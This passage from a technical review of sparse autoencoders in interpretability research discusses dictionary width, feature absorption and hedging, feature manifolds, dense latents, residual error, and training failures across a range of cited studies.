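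Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their early levels are narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues gave those levels less weight in the loss. In synthetic data with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 made hedging and absorption almost cancel, and the SAE came close to the true features. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several scores over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. But they showed that one weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

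### Too many latents

The parent–child example showed that an L1 penalty favours a single atom over two that are active together. With enough latents, a dictionary can represent each input with a single atom. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that, in the limit of unlimited width, some optimal dictionary has one atom for each ray of data. A ray here is a half-line from the offset that contains at least one activation.

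The number of atoms needed depends on the offset and the penalty. When the penalty is very small, each activation adds a loss proportional to its distance from the offset, so the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the lowest average distance to the data. With the penalty written as $\lambda\|\hat z\|_1$, activations within $\lambda/2$ of the offset need no atom. In one test, the data formed a cross in the plane, and a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

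The same analysis gives a test for whether a dictionary is wide enough. If any residual is longer than $\lambda/2$, adding another latent can lower the loss. If no residual is that long and the dictionary is at a local minimum, that minimum is also global.

Language-model SAEs are far from this limit, since they train on far more activations than they have latents. But the same pressure applies at ordinary widths. With $\lambda = 0.2$, perpendicular features of strength 1 and no offset, an atom for a missing feature lowers the loss by 0.81 on each input that contains it. An atom for a pair of features that already have their own atoms lowers the loss by about 0.11 on each input that contains both. If the two features are independent and each occurs on 1% of inputs, the pair's atom lowers the average loss more than an atom for any feature rarer than about one input in 76,000. A thousand such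 features form almost 500,000 pairs. An L1-trained dictionary can therefore start adding combinations well before it has represented all the rare features.

Replacing the penalty with a cap at the true number of active features removes this incentive, but noise can create another. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the data come from a true dictionary of $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, with at most $k$ active and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. It also assumes unlimited training data and the best possible code for every input. If the learned dictionary's width is at least of order $m^2d$ and the codes are bounded, some dictionary has an expected error lower than the true dictionary's by order $k\sigma^2$, although its atoms miss the true ones by an average squared distance of at least order $\sigma^2$, and a stronger signal does not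 prevent this.

The proof fills the oversized dictionary with atoms close to every combination of two true atoms. Using $k$ of these is almost as good as using $2k$ true atoms, and the extra freedom is used to fit noise. Similarly, extra components in a mixture model fit clusters whose shapes don't match the model's assumptions.

The theorem is weaker evidence about SAEs than it may seem. With 4,096 true atoms in 768 dimensions, $m^2d$ is about 13 billion, although a smaller excess might be enough. It also compares a very wide dictionary with the much narrower true one. A wide dictionary that contained all the true atoms and used its other atoms to fit noise might do just as well, so the theorem doesn't show that the best oversized dictionary lacks the true atoms.

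Chidambaram and colleagues propose hiding some coordinates of each data point, computing the code from the others, and measuring the error only on the hidden ones. Fitting noise in the visible coordinates then doesn't help, because the noise in the hidden ones is independent. In their experiments, this method recovered the true atoms better than the usual loss did, especially when the dictionary was much too wide. But it depends on independent noise, and the part of a network's activation that an SAE leaves out probably includes real features, which affect many coordinates together.

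### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs find a network's basic units, a larger dictionary should add missing units and keep the ones already found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness is to move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction carries information that was missing, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. The test covered eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma-2-2B. Latents whose atoms had no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, as one would expect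 of any dictionary that is too narrow. For example, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had no close match in the 768-latent one, including a latent that fired on the phrase "make sure".

Some of the duplicating latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. For example, a small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs only one active latent per object instead of two.

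To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a first one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, used about four to reconstruct each atom, and explained 55% of the atoms' variance. It split the atom of an Albert Einstein latent into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's atoms also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

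These experiments show that many learned atoms are mixtures, but they don't show that the network lacks atomic features. Absorption and hedging would produce the same kind of mixtures from atomic features, and a meta-SAE would then split them into their parts. The L0 of the GPT-2 SAEs also stayed between 35 and 44 while their width increased 128-fold. If a typical activation contains more features than that, training strongly favors wider dictionaries that combine them. The results therefore don't separate the effect of width from the effect of too low an L0.

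### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that stable units exist and that larger SAEs with the right sparsity will find more of them. Their theory starts from one postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input $s$, the network's representation is exactly

$$x(s) = Dz(s),$$

where $D$ has $M$ unit-length atoms and $z(s)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, none of them negative. $D$ must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property at order $2K$, so that two different sparse codes can't give the same activation.

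Their uniqueness theorem compares the true dictionary with rivals of other sizes, whereas earlier results fixed the size in advance. It assumes that the inputs combine every set of $K$ atoms in sufficiently varied strengths. Any rival that meets the same conditions and represents every input exactly must use at least $K$ atoms on some input. If the rival has fewer atoms than the true dictionary's $M$, it must use at least $2K$ on some input. If it has exactly $M$ atoms and never uses more than $K$ on an input, it is the true dictionary up to relabelling.

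The theorem thus rules out a more economical exact description, but it allows wider dictionaries that use $K$ or more active atoms. It also doesn't apply directly to SAEs, whose dictionaries are probably too narrow and whose reconstructions are not exact. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Suppose that

- exactly $K$ features are active on every input, and the SAE may use up to $K$ latents;
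- whenever one feature is active, every other feature has at least some fixed probability of being inactive;
- the strengths of the active features vary over a full range, with a density bounded above and below;
- the squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for a dictionary of $m$ atoms.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, with features in order from most to least common. The dictionary then recovers, to any chosen accuracy short of perfect, the direction and activity of every feature for which

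$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j .$$

The constant $C$ depends on the accuracy but not on $m$ or $M$. So a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common features, as long as the features beyond its capacity are rare enough in total. The proof shows that if the dictionary accurately reconstructs all activations built from some set of $K$ true atoms, a single set of $K$ learned atoms must span nearly the same space. The intersections of these spans then identify individual atoms, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

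The guarantee covers few features. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the right-hand side is proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 even with $C = 1$. If frequencies fall as $1/i$, roughly as word frequencies do, the guarantee covers no features unless the dictionary has room for more than a third of them all. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

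Another theorem covers hierarchies in which each parent has two children and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary has latents whose activity matches the parent and each child, although the children's directions remain partly undetermined. This is compatible with the earlier finding that absorption always lowers the loss, because that example assumed both features had a fixed strength, so one atom could reconstruct their sum exactly. In this theorem the strengths vary separately, and a single atom can't reproduce every mixture. The SAE can also use enough latents for both features, with no penalty for doing so.

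### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions respectively. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts and raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

If SAEs of increasing size recover more of the same features, many atoms in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each atom could have only one match in each larger SAE. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger SAEs. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Persistence was somewhat lower when $k$ stayed at 128 for all widths.

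Only 48.5% of the atoms in Gemini's 32,768-latent SAE persisted in both larger dictionaries. But two SAEs of that width trained from different random starting points shared only 54.5% of their atoms, so differences between training runs may explain much of the apparent change with width.

SAEs trained on different data should also share the features common in both datasets. Across five training sets, one containing only Wikipedia-based data and another containing none, SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. Principal component analysis, which depends heavily on the data distribution, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

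The third test used hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of each hierarchy, the best single latent detected the categories most accurately, on average, at one of the two largest widths. Words starting with "a" show how a latent for a parent category can disappear and then return as width increases. In the 512-latent Gemini SAE, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% of the "ab" words. At 131,072 latents, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of every group.

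The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may happen mainly because the limit on active latents is too low. Their conclusion agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and suggests a different reading of the GPT-2 experiments, in which L0 barely changed.

The tests show that SAEs find many of the same approximate directions, which is more stability than the literature on splitting had suggested. But like agreement between runs, persistence doesn't show that atoms are correct, since the merged atom for French contracts would persist at every width. The threshold is also too lenient to show how accurate the directions are. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46°, so a correct atom in one SAE would match a fully absorbed atom, 45° away, in another. The hedged atom that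 was 13° from its parent feature would pass easily.

### Where the two sides differ

The theoretical results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different assumptions about width, sparsity and noise.

| Source | Width | Sparsity | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Correct | Cap below the true number of active features | No noise | True atoms are not a local minimum |
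| Chanin and colleagues | Too small | L1 penalty or a cap | Correlated features, no noise | Atoms mix in missing features |
| *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* | Unlimited | L1 penalty | Any | One atom per ray is optimal |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Far too large | Cap at the true number | Gaussian noise | Wrong atoms can beat the true dictionary |
| Peng and colleagues | Too small | Cap at the true number | No noise, varied strengths | Sufficiently common features are recovered |

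In a narrow dictionary, hedging tilts an atom towards features that the dictionary lacks, and the recovery principle limits the tilt when those features are rare in total. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a network's activity comes from rare features, which nobody has measured directly, and partly about whether a single $K$ describes every input. Lubana and colleagues found that later tokens seem to carry more concepts, which suggests that it does not, at least inside language models. A single $K$ may suit embeddings of whole texts better.

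The most useful experiment would vary width and L0 independently on a language model's internal activations, which Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested. If atomic features exist, raising L0 to a suitable level should make combined latents such as "blue square" rarer, and lost parent features should return in wide dictionaries. If combined latents keep multiplying at every L0 that still gives usable latents, the theory is probably wrong for those activations, or the features are too numerous for any practical dictionary.

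The angles between matched atoms would be more informative than the share of matches above a similarity threshold. The recovery principle applies at any accuracy short of perfect, so for the most common features, cosine similarities between successively wider SAEs should approach 1. If the similarities level off at 0.8 or 0.9, at least one of the dictionaries must still contain mixtures.

Interpreting persistence also requires a null model, such as synthetic vectors with the same averages and correlations as the embeddings but no sparse features. Principal component analysis doesn't provide one, because it is a different method applied to the same data. If 70% of atoms also persisted across widths in dictionaries trained on the synthetic vectors, the 70% figure would be little evidence that atomic features exist.

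## What is learned when features are dense, curved or multidimensional?

Choosing a better width or L0 cannot help if the network's variables don't have the form the dictionary assumes. No single sparse latent can match a variable that curves through several dimensions or is active on most tokens.

### Weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the weekday circle with ordinary SAEs in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They linked atoms whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, treated each connected group as a cluster, and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, three clusters placed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral 7B had similar clusters for weekdays and months.

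They count a feature that occupies a plane as two-dimensional only if it is not reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as with dog breeds. When they scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by how far each was from both cases, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have weekday circles, but GPT-2 solved only 8 of 49 problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, while Mistral solved 31. Overwriting the weekday's position on the circle in Mistral's early layers, with the rest of the activation set to its average, shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane taken from the clustered atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task, so a group of atoms can locate something the network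 uses.

It is less clear that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very early" and "very late" move a weekday towards its neighbours, as if the angle represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

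When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the weekday circle in an early layer, the model's later activations changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation inwards along one day's radius, not along the arc to the other day. In web text, the positions formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

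These results favour seven discrete states, one for each day. If so, seven atoms describe the occupied positions well, and the angles between them preserve the calendar order. That would weaken the standard counterexample to one-dimensional features. Some of the evidence is indirect, because Gupta and colleagues assume that the model's typical activations lie where small changes have little effect, an assumption they say needs more study. They also note that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, so colour or temperature could behave differently.

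### Covering a circle with atoms

For a variable that really is continuous, let activations spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, and let the dictionary have $m$ evenly spaced atoms in the same plane. Suppose there is no offset and an optimiser chooses the codes. Three atoms already reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two neighbouring atoms. But a point midway between two atoms needs a total strength of $1/\cos(\pi/m)$, while a point on an atom needs only 1. The average strength for exact reconstruction is

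$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m},$$

which is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. More atoms keep lowering the L1 penalty, even though they add nothing to the reconstruction. Each latent covers a smaller arc as the dictionary grows. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it fires within about 43° of its atom when there are eight atoms, and within about 14° when there are 24.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this tiling in ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents. They worried that a wide SAE might use its latents for finer tilings of common manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and never learn rarer features.

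A single circle takes few atoms away from rarer features. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a twelfth atom lowers the loss by about 0.0008 on each input that contains the circle, compared with 0.81, as given earlier, for an atom that represents a missing feature. The circle therefore receives 11 atoms before a feature a thousand times rarer receives one. At $\lambda = 0.02$ it receives six. Because the benefit of each additional atom falls as $1/m^3$, the circle receives only about 110 atoms at $\lambda = 0.2$ before even a feature a million times rarer receives one. A TopK SAE with two active latents available for the circle gains nothing from more than three atoms.

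Higher-dimensional surfaces could absorb many more latents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents assigned to a feature reduce its loss to a multiple of $n^{-\beta}$. The number of features found grows in proportion to the SAE's width if $\beta > \alpha$, but latents accumulate on the manifolds of common features if $\beta < \alpha$. In one simulation with $\beta < \alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured $\beta$ at about 0.05.

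They do not settle which case applies to real SAEs. They suggest that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents. However, those rates fell roughly as $i^{-0.57}$ to $i^{-0.74}$, which would make $\alpha$ negative by their own formula and so count against the bad case. Absorption and tiling also distort firing rates, so neither conclusion about $\alpha$ is reliable.

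### The geometry an encoder assumes

When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the tiling stopped. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, enough for one in each direction along every axis. They consider this the more realistic case, and Engels and colleagues found that weekday activations vary in radius.

The encoder probably explains the change. In an ideal dictionary, one atom can represent every point along its ray, so varying the radius would not remove the benefit of extra atoms. But a ReLU latent fires on one side of a straight line, and no line selects the same narrow range of directions at every radius. For example, a latent that fires within 26° of its atom at radius 0.5 fires within 77° at radius 2. JumpReLU SAEs have the same limitation, and their losses also levelled off. TopK selects latents by comparing their activations,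 so its latents might continue to tile.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, derive such limits from a common description of encoders. The encoder first computes a vector $v$ with a linear map and an offset, then returns the nearest code in a permitted set $S$:

$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2 .$$

If $S$ is the set of all nonnegative codes, projecting onto it gives ReLU. Each latent then activates independently of the others, so the region where it is active has a flat boundary. If $S$ also limits codes to $k$ active latents, the projection gives TopK. A latent can then be active only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so its region is a wedge of directions. A concept whose region has neither shape may have no latent of its own.

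Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic clusters in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a latent that detected a cluster accurately only if a straight line could separate it from the rest. TopK SAEs also struggled with the cluster that no line could separate. In a test in 128 dimensions, the clusters had different intrinsic dimensions. TopK SAEs reconstructed clusters with more than $k$ intrinsic dimensions poorly, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted their number of active latents to some extent. The paper reports similar limitations in a small language model trained on formal languages and in DINOv2, an image model.

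Their alternative, SpaDE, computes each latent's activity from the squared distance between the activation and a learned prototype, and it forces the activities to add up to 1. Its latents can therefore fire on bounded regions of many shapes, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE detected both kinds of cluster well. That is a fair demonstration of the argument, but they designed SpaDE for the two properties they tested. The fixed total also means that one latent can become more active only if others become less so. This assumption suits features that are alternatives to one another better than independent features that add together.

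### Curves in a language model's dictionary

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways an SAE might represent a manifold. It might represent the manifold compactly, with a small fixed group of atoms whose span contains it, shatter it into separate regions covered by different latents, or dilute it among many latents whose regions overlap. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to a compact representation at an intermediate $k$. At a higher $k$, redundant latents diluted the shapes.

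The study then examined five SAE designs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as years, colours and temperature. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the dimension of the space containing the manifold, which indicates dilution. Individual latents could also be misleading. Some year latents fired every ten years, on years with the same final digit, and others carried information about the decade, so a researcher who looked at only one would not see that it belonged to a representation of time.

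Finding the whole group is difficult. Atoms that cover opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and two atoms that span its plane may be perpendicular, so cosine similarity can miss the connection. Engels and colleagues' method can still work when neighbouring atoms form an unbroken chain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* instead looks at which latents fire together. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ otherwise, it fits

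$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. Given the other latents, $J_{ij}$ is positive when two latents tend to fire together and negative when they tend to exclude each other. Latents that span a plane together should have positive values, and latents that cover separate arcs should have negative ones, so a strong value of either sign suggests a shared manifold. In a comparison using only three latents per concept, these values separated the groups for colours, days and temperature. A simpler measure of how often latents fire together also separated them, but cosine similarity did not.

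Tiling is another reason why training runs disagree. An evenly filled circle has the same rotational symmetry as the earlier Gaussian example, so two runs can learn different atoms but the same plane. The conditions for agreement in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* do not rule this out. A dictionary that exactly reconstructs the circle violates them because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. Comparing the planes that groups of atoms span would be a fairer test of such runs than comparing atoms one by one.

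### Dense latents and opposed pairs

A variable can also violate the sparsity assumption by being active too often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder weights and atom point almost exactly the opposite way, so the two together represent a single line.

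*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the pairs from an exact solution for activations that are a single number $x$. When the L1 penalty is very small, the best offset is again the geometric median, which for a single number is the ordinary median. If $x$ takes its lowest value on more than half of all inputs, the median equals that value and one latent represents everything above it. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and the dictionary uses two latents with opposite atoms. More latents never help, even if some values form a clump far from the rest.

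Suppose a variable is zero on 40% of inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the others. With the offset at the variable's median, 1/6, the average strength is 0.283, compared with 0.300 for a single latent and an offset of zero. One latent fires on the half of inputs above 1/6, and the other fires on the half below, most strongly when the variable is zero. An SAE can therefore contain a latent that fires most strongly when the feature is absent. If the variable were zero on 60% of inputs, one latent would be enough.

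This also explains why dense latents rarely fire on more than half of all tokens. The solution may not predict exact frequencies, because it assumes an L1 penalty and a single variable, whereas Sun and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. But they also found that the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values, as the explanation implies, so the division into two latents comes from the SAE.

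Researchers have disagreed about whether the underlying line is also an artifact. Some suspected that dense latents are a by-product of training, because they are hard to interpret from the text they fire on. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the space spanned by an SAE's dense atoms from the activations and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

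This is good evidence that dense latents reflect dense variation in the activations, but weaker evidence that each line is a separate variable in the network. Activations with ten directions of high Gaussian variance would give the same result, because an SAE would represent those directions with dense latents and would stop using dense latents if the directions were removed. If the ten variances were equal, the choice of axes would again be arbitrary.

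The evidence that particular dense latents represent meaningful directions comes from what they do. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Another raises or lowers the scores of tokens according to their first letter, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Others lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one of these changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out they are) far more than removing a typical latent did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the normalisation step through which they expected the latent to act.

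Some lines seem to be real but have no fixed meaning. One pair of latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. For the pairs that responded best to steering, Sun and colleagues asked a language model which latent's examples the steered text resembled. Its answer was uncertain in at most about 5% of cases when the examples came from the same context as the steered text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. A single label for such a latent would be wrong in most texts, even if the network uses the direction.

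### Structure in the residual

If the dictionary model were correct and the SAE estimated it perfectly, the residual would be the noise $\xi$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) examined the residuals of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Linear functions of the activation predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual, and usually 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

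The first result is less surprising than it looks, because noise is part of the activation. If noise accounts for 20% of the variance along some direction, a linear function of the activation can predict 20% of the noise's variance along that direction. The second result is stronger evidence against the model, because the squared length of noise with constant variance would be almost unpredictable.

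Missing features would explain the second result. Suppose the residual is a sum of perpendicular features with directions $d_i$, each with a fixed strength $s_i$ when active, and the rest of the activation is perpendicular to them. The product of the activation $x$ with $a = \sum_i s_i d_i$ is then

$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} s_i^2 ,$$

which is exactly the squared length of the residual. This explanation blames the dictionary's width, not the form of the features.

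Width does not seem to be the whole problem. For one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that an SAE of width $m$ leaves unexplained as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}.$$

The curve falls from about 31% at 16,000 latents to 22% at a million, but never below 18.6%. Adding the linear prediction of the residual to the SAE's reconstruction left about 12% unexplained at every width, so larger SAEs reduced only the linearly predictable part. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width.

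Tiled curves are one possible source of nonlinear error. If eight atoms cover a circle and only one can be active at a time, the residual contains 5% of the variance, and a linear function of the activation predicts only 5% of that residual. But this error falls as $1/m^2$ with the number of atoms $m$, so low-dimensional curves would not leave a constant 12%. Higher-dimensional surfaces might come closer to a constant error, because their errors shrink more slowly.

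Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of SAE error consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces, while the linear part contains missing features and a dense component. They tested this division by using an SAE's own reconstructions as activations and adding known noise. Their estimates of the two parts correlated with the noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method did not work on synthetic activations built from random directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged.

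The encoder is apparently not the main source of those errors. A slower algorithm that searched for better codes with the same atoms and L0 reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part. Sparsity is therefore a plausible cause, since an L0 of 60 is well below the 200 or so at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measures stopped improving in smaller models. The constant 12% may therefore partly reflect how few latents the SAEs could use, not only curved or dense features.

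Whatever its source, the nonlinear part of the residual affects the language model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. New SAEs trained on the two parts explained about 46% of the variance in the linear part and 41% in the nonlinear part, whereas a good model of the activations would have left little for them to explain. The latents from the linear part were slightly easier to interpret.

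## Does training reach the best-fitting dictionary?

Most of the theory so far describes dictionaries that minimise a loss, usually with an optimiser computing the best code for every input. A trained SAE's dictionary is the one gradient descent has reached when training stops, and a single-pass encoder computes its codes. The encoder may be too simple to find the best codes. Training may also end at a poor local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss even though a much better dictionary exists. If separate runs end with different atoms, they can't all be close to one best fit.

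### What a single-pass encoder cannot compute

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU must produce codes that fall short of the best ones when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This shortfall, called the amortisation gap, remains even if an optimiser could recover every code exactly.

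The proof compares ranks. Suppose there are $N$ features in $M < N$ dimensions, and let $A_{ij}$ be the amount that feature $j$, at strength 1, adds to the input of latent $i$. Latent $i$ must output the strength of feature $i$ whether or not feature $j$ is present, so $A_{ij} = 0$ whenever $i \ne j$. The diagonal entries can't be zero, because each latent's output must vary with its feature. $A$ therefore has rank $N$. But $A$ is the product of the $N \times M$ encoder matrix and the $M \times N$ dictionary, so its rank is at most $M$. An offset doesn't help, because it adds the same amount with or without feature $j$. TopK doesn't help either if feature strengths vary, because it passes the inputs of the selected latents through unchanged.

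The theorem requires exact recovery of every possible code, so it doesn't show that the gap is large. O'Neill and colleagues point out that, according to earlier results, a single-pass encoder can approximately recover most randomly drawn codes if its weights start near the true dictionary.

One experiment compared ways of computing codes on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. The codes' score was the average absolute correlation between each latent's activity and that of the true feature matched to it. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than an SAE's encoder, and optimising the code for each input scored highest. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the SAE on codes and about 10% higher on atoms. A weak encoder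 can therefore make the dictionary worse too, although this experiment used only 2,048 data points.

A stronger encoder does not always learn better features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on large synthetic datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. One SAE used matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over. It improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

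### Better codes with the same atoms

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that replacing a trained SAE's encoder with an optimiser did little to improve feature recovery, which suggests that the main problem is the learned dictionary. They used synthetic data with up to 10,000 features, usually ten of them active. Using the SAE's dictionary, the optimiser reached correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.4. It recovered the features almost perfectly at every size when given the true dictionary, so the activations contained enough information to recover them. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between optimising codes and updating atoms, reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems.

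The failure came from the atoms' directions. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning and a TopK SAE both reached an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true directions (0.93 for the TopK SAE), but the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did worse. With 5,000 features, every method failed, averaging about 0.2 to 0.35. The codes were also wrong. Where ten features were active, the ReLU SAE used about 120 latents, of which around 1% matched active features. The TopK SAE used the right number of latents, but only 3% of them matched.

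The failure at 5,000 features may be partly due to a shortage of data, since each feature occurred in only about ten of the 5,000 training examples. A shortage of data can't explain the results with 100 features, where the classical method reached a score of 0.98 with 1,000 examples, while TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000.

Better codes help when the atoms are already good. In the problem with 100 features, the TopK dictionary scored about 0.87 once an optimiser computed the codes. In the synthetic experiments in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate sparse-coding algorithm raised the overlap in active latents from 0.487 to 0.914 for SAEs that allowed negative values, whose atoms nearly agreed between runs. It raised the overlap only from 0.113 to 0.172 for plain TopK SAEs, whose atoms agreed poorly. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also reports that optimising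 each code with the dictionary fixed gave better codes in synthetic data with thousands of features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then started classical dictionary learning from the TopK SAE's atoms. The score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while a random start needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The SAE had therefore stopped close to a better dictionary. Training may still have minimised the SAE's own loss, because the best atoms for a single-pass encoder may differ from the best atoms for an optimiser.

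### How training can get stuck

The reconstruction error is convex in the atoms when the codes are fixed, and convex in the codes when the atoms are fixed. Neither problem alone has spurious local minima, but the joint problem can. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* studies these minima and the structure that
 gives rise to them, which it calls piecewise biconvex.

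A small example shows how training can get stuck in a local minimum. Three features are active one at a time, each at strength 1. The dictionary has three atoms, and an optimiser may use only one of them per input. The first feature is perpendicular to the other two, which are 60° apart. Suppose two atoms start at the first feature's direction and the third starts between the other two features. The third atom settles halfway, 30° from each, and leaves a squared error of 0.25 whenever either feature is active. One of the duplicate atoms could help remove this error, but it would have to move more than 60° before it matched either feature better than the third atom does. No small change to the atoms lowers the loss, even though the true dictionary has no error.

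The halfway atom looks like a merged feature, but neither a hierarchy nor a sparsity penalty caused the merging here. More data would not separate the two features, but a different starting point might.

### 200 fits without a recovery

Levine's agenda proposed an experiment to map when an SAE recovers a known dictionary and when it merges nested features. Plascencia (2026) ran part of this experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* and found neither outcome.

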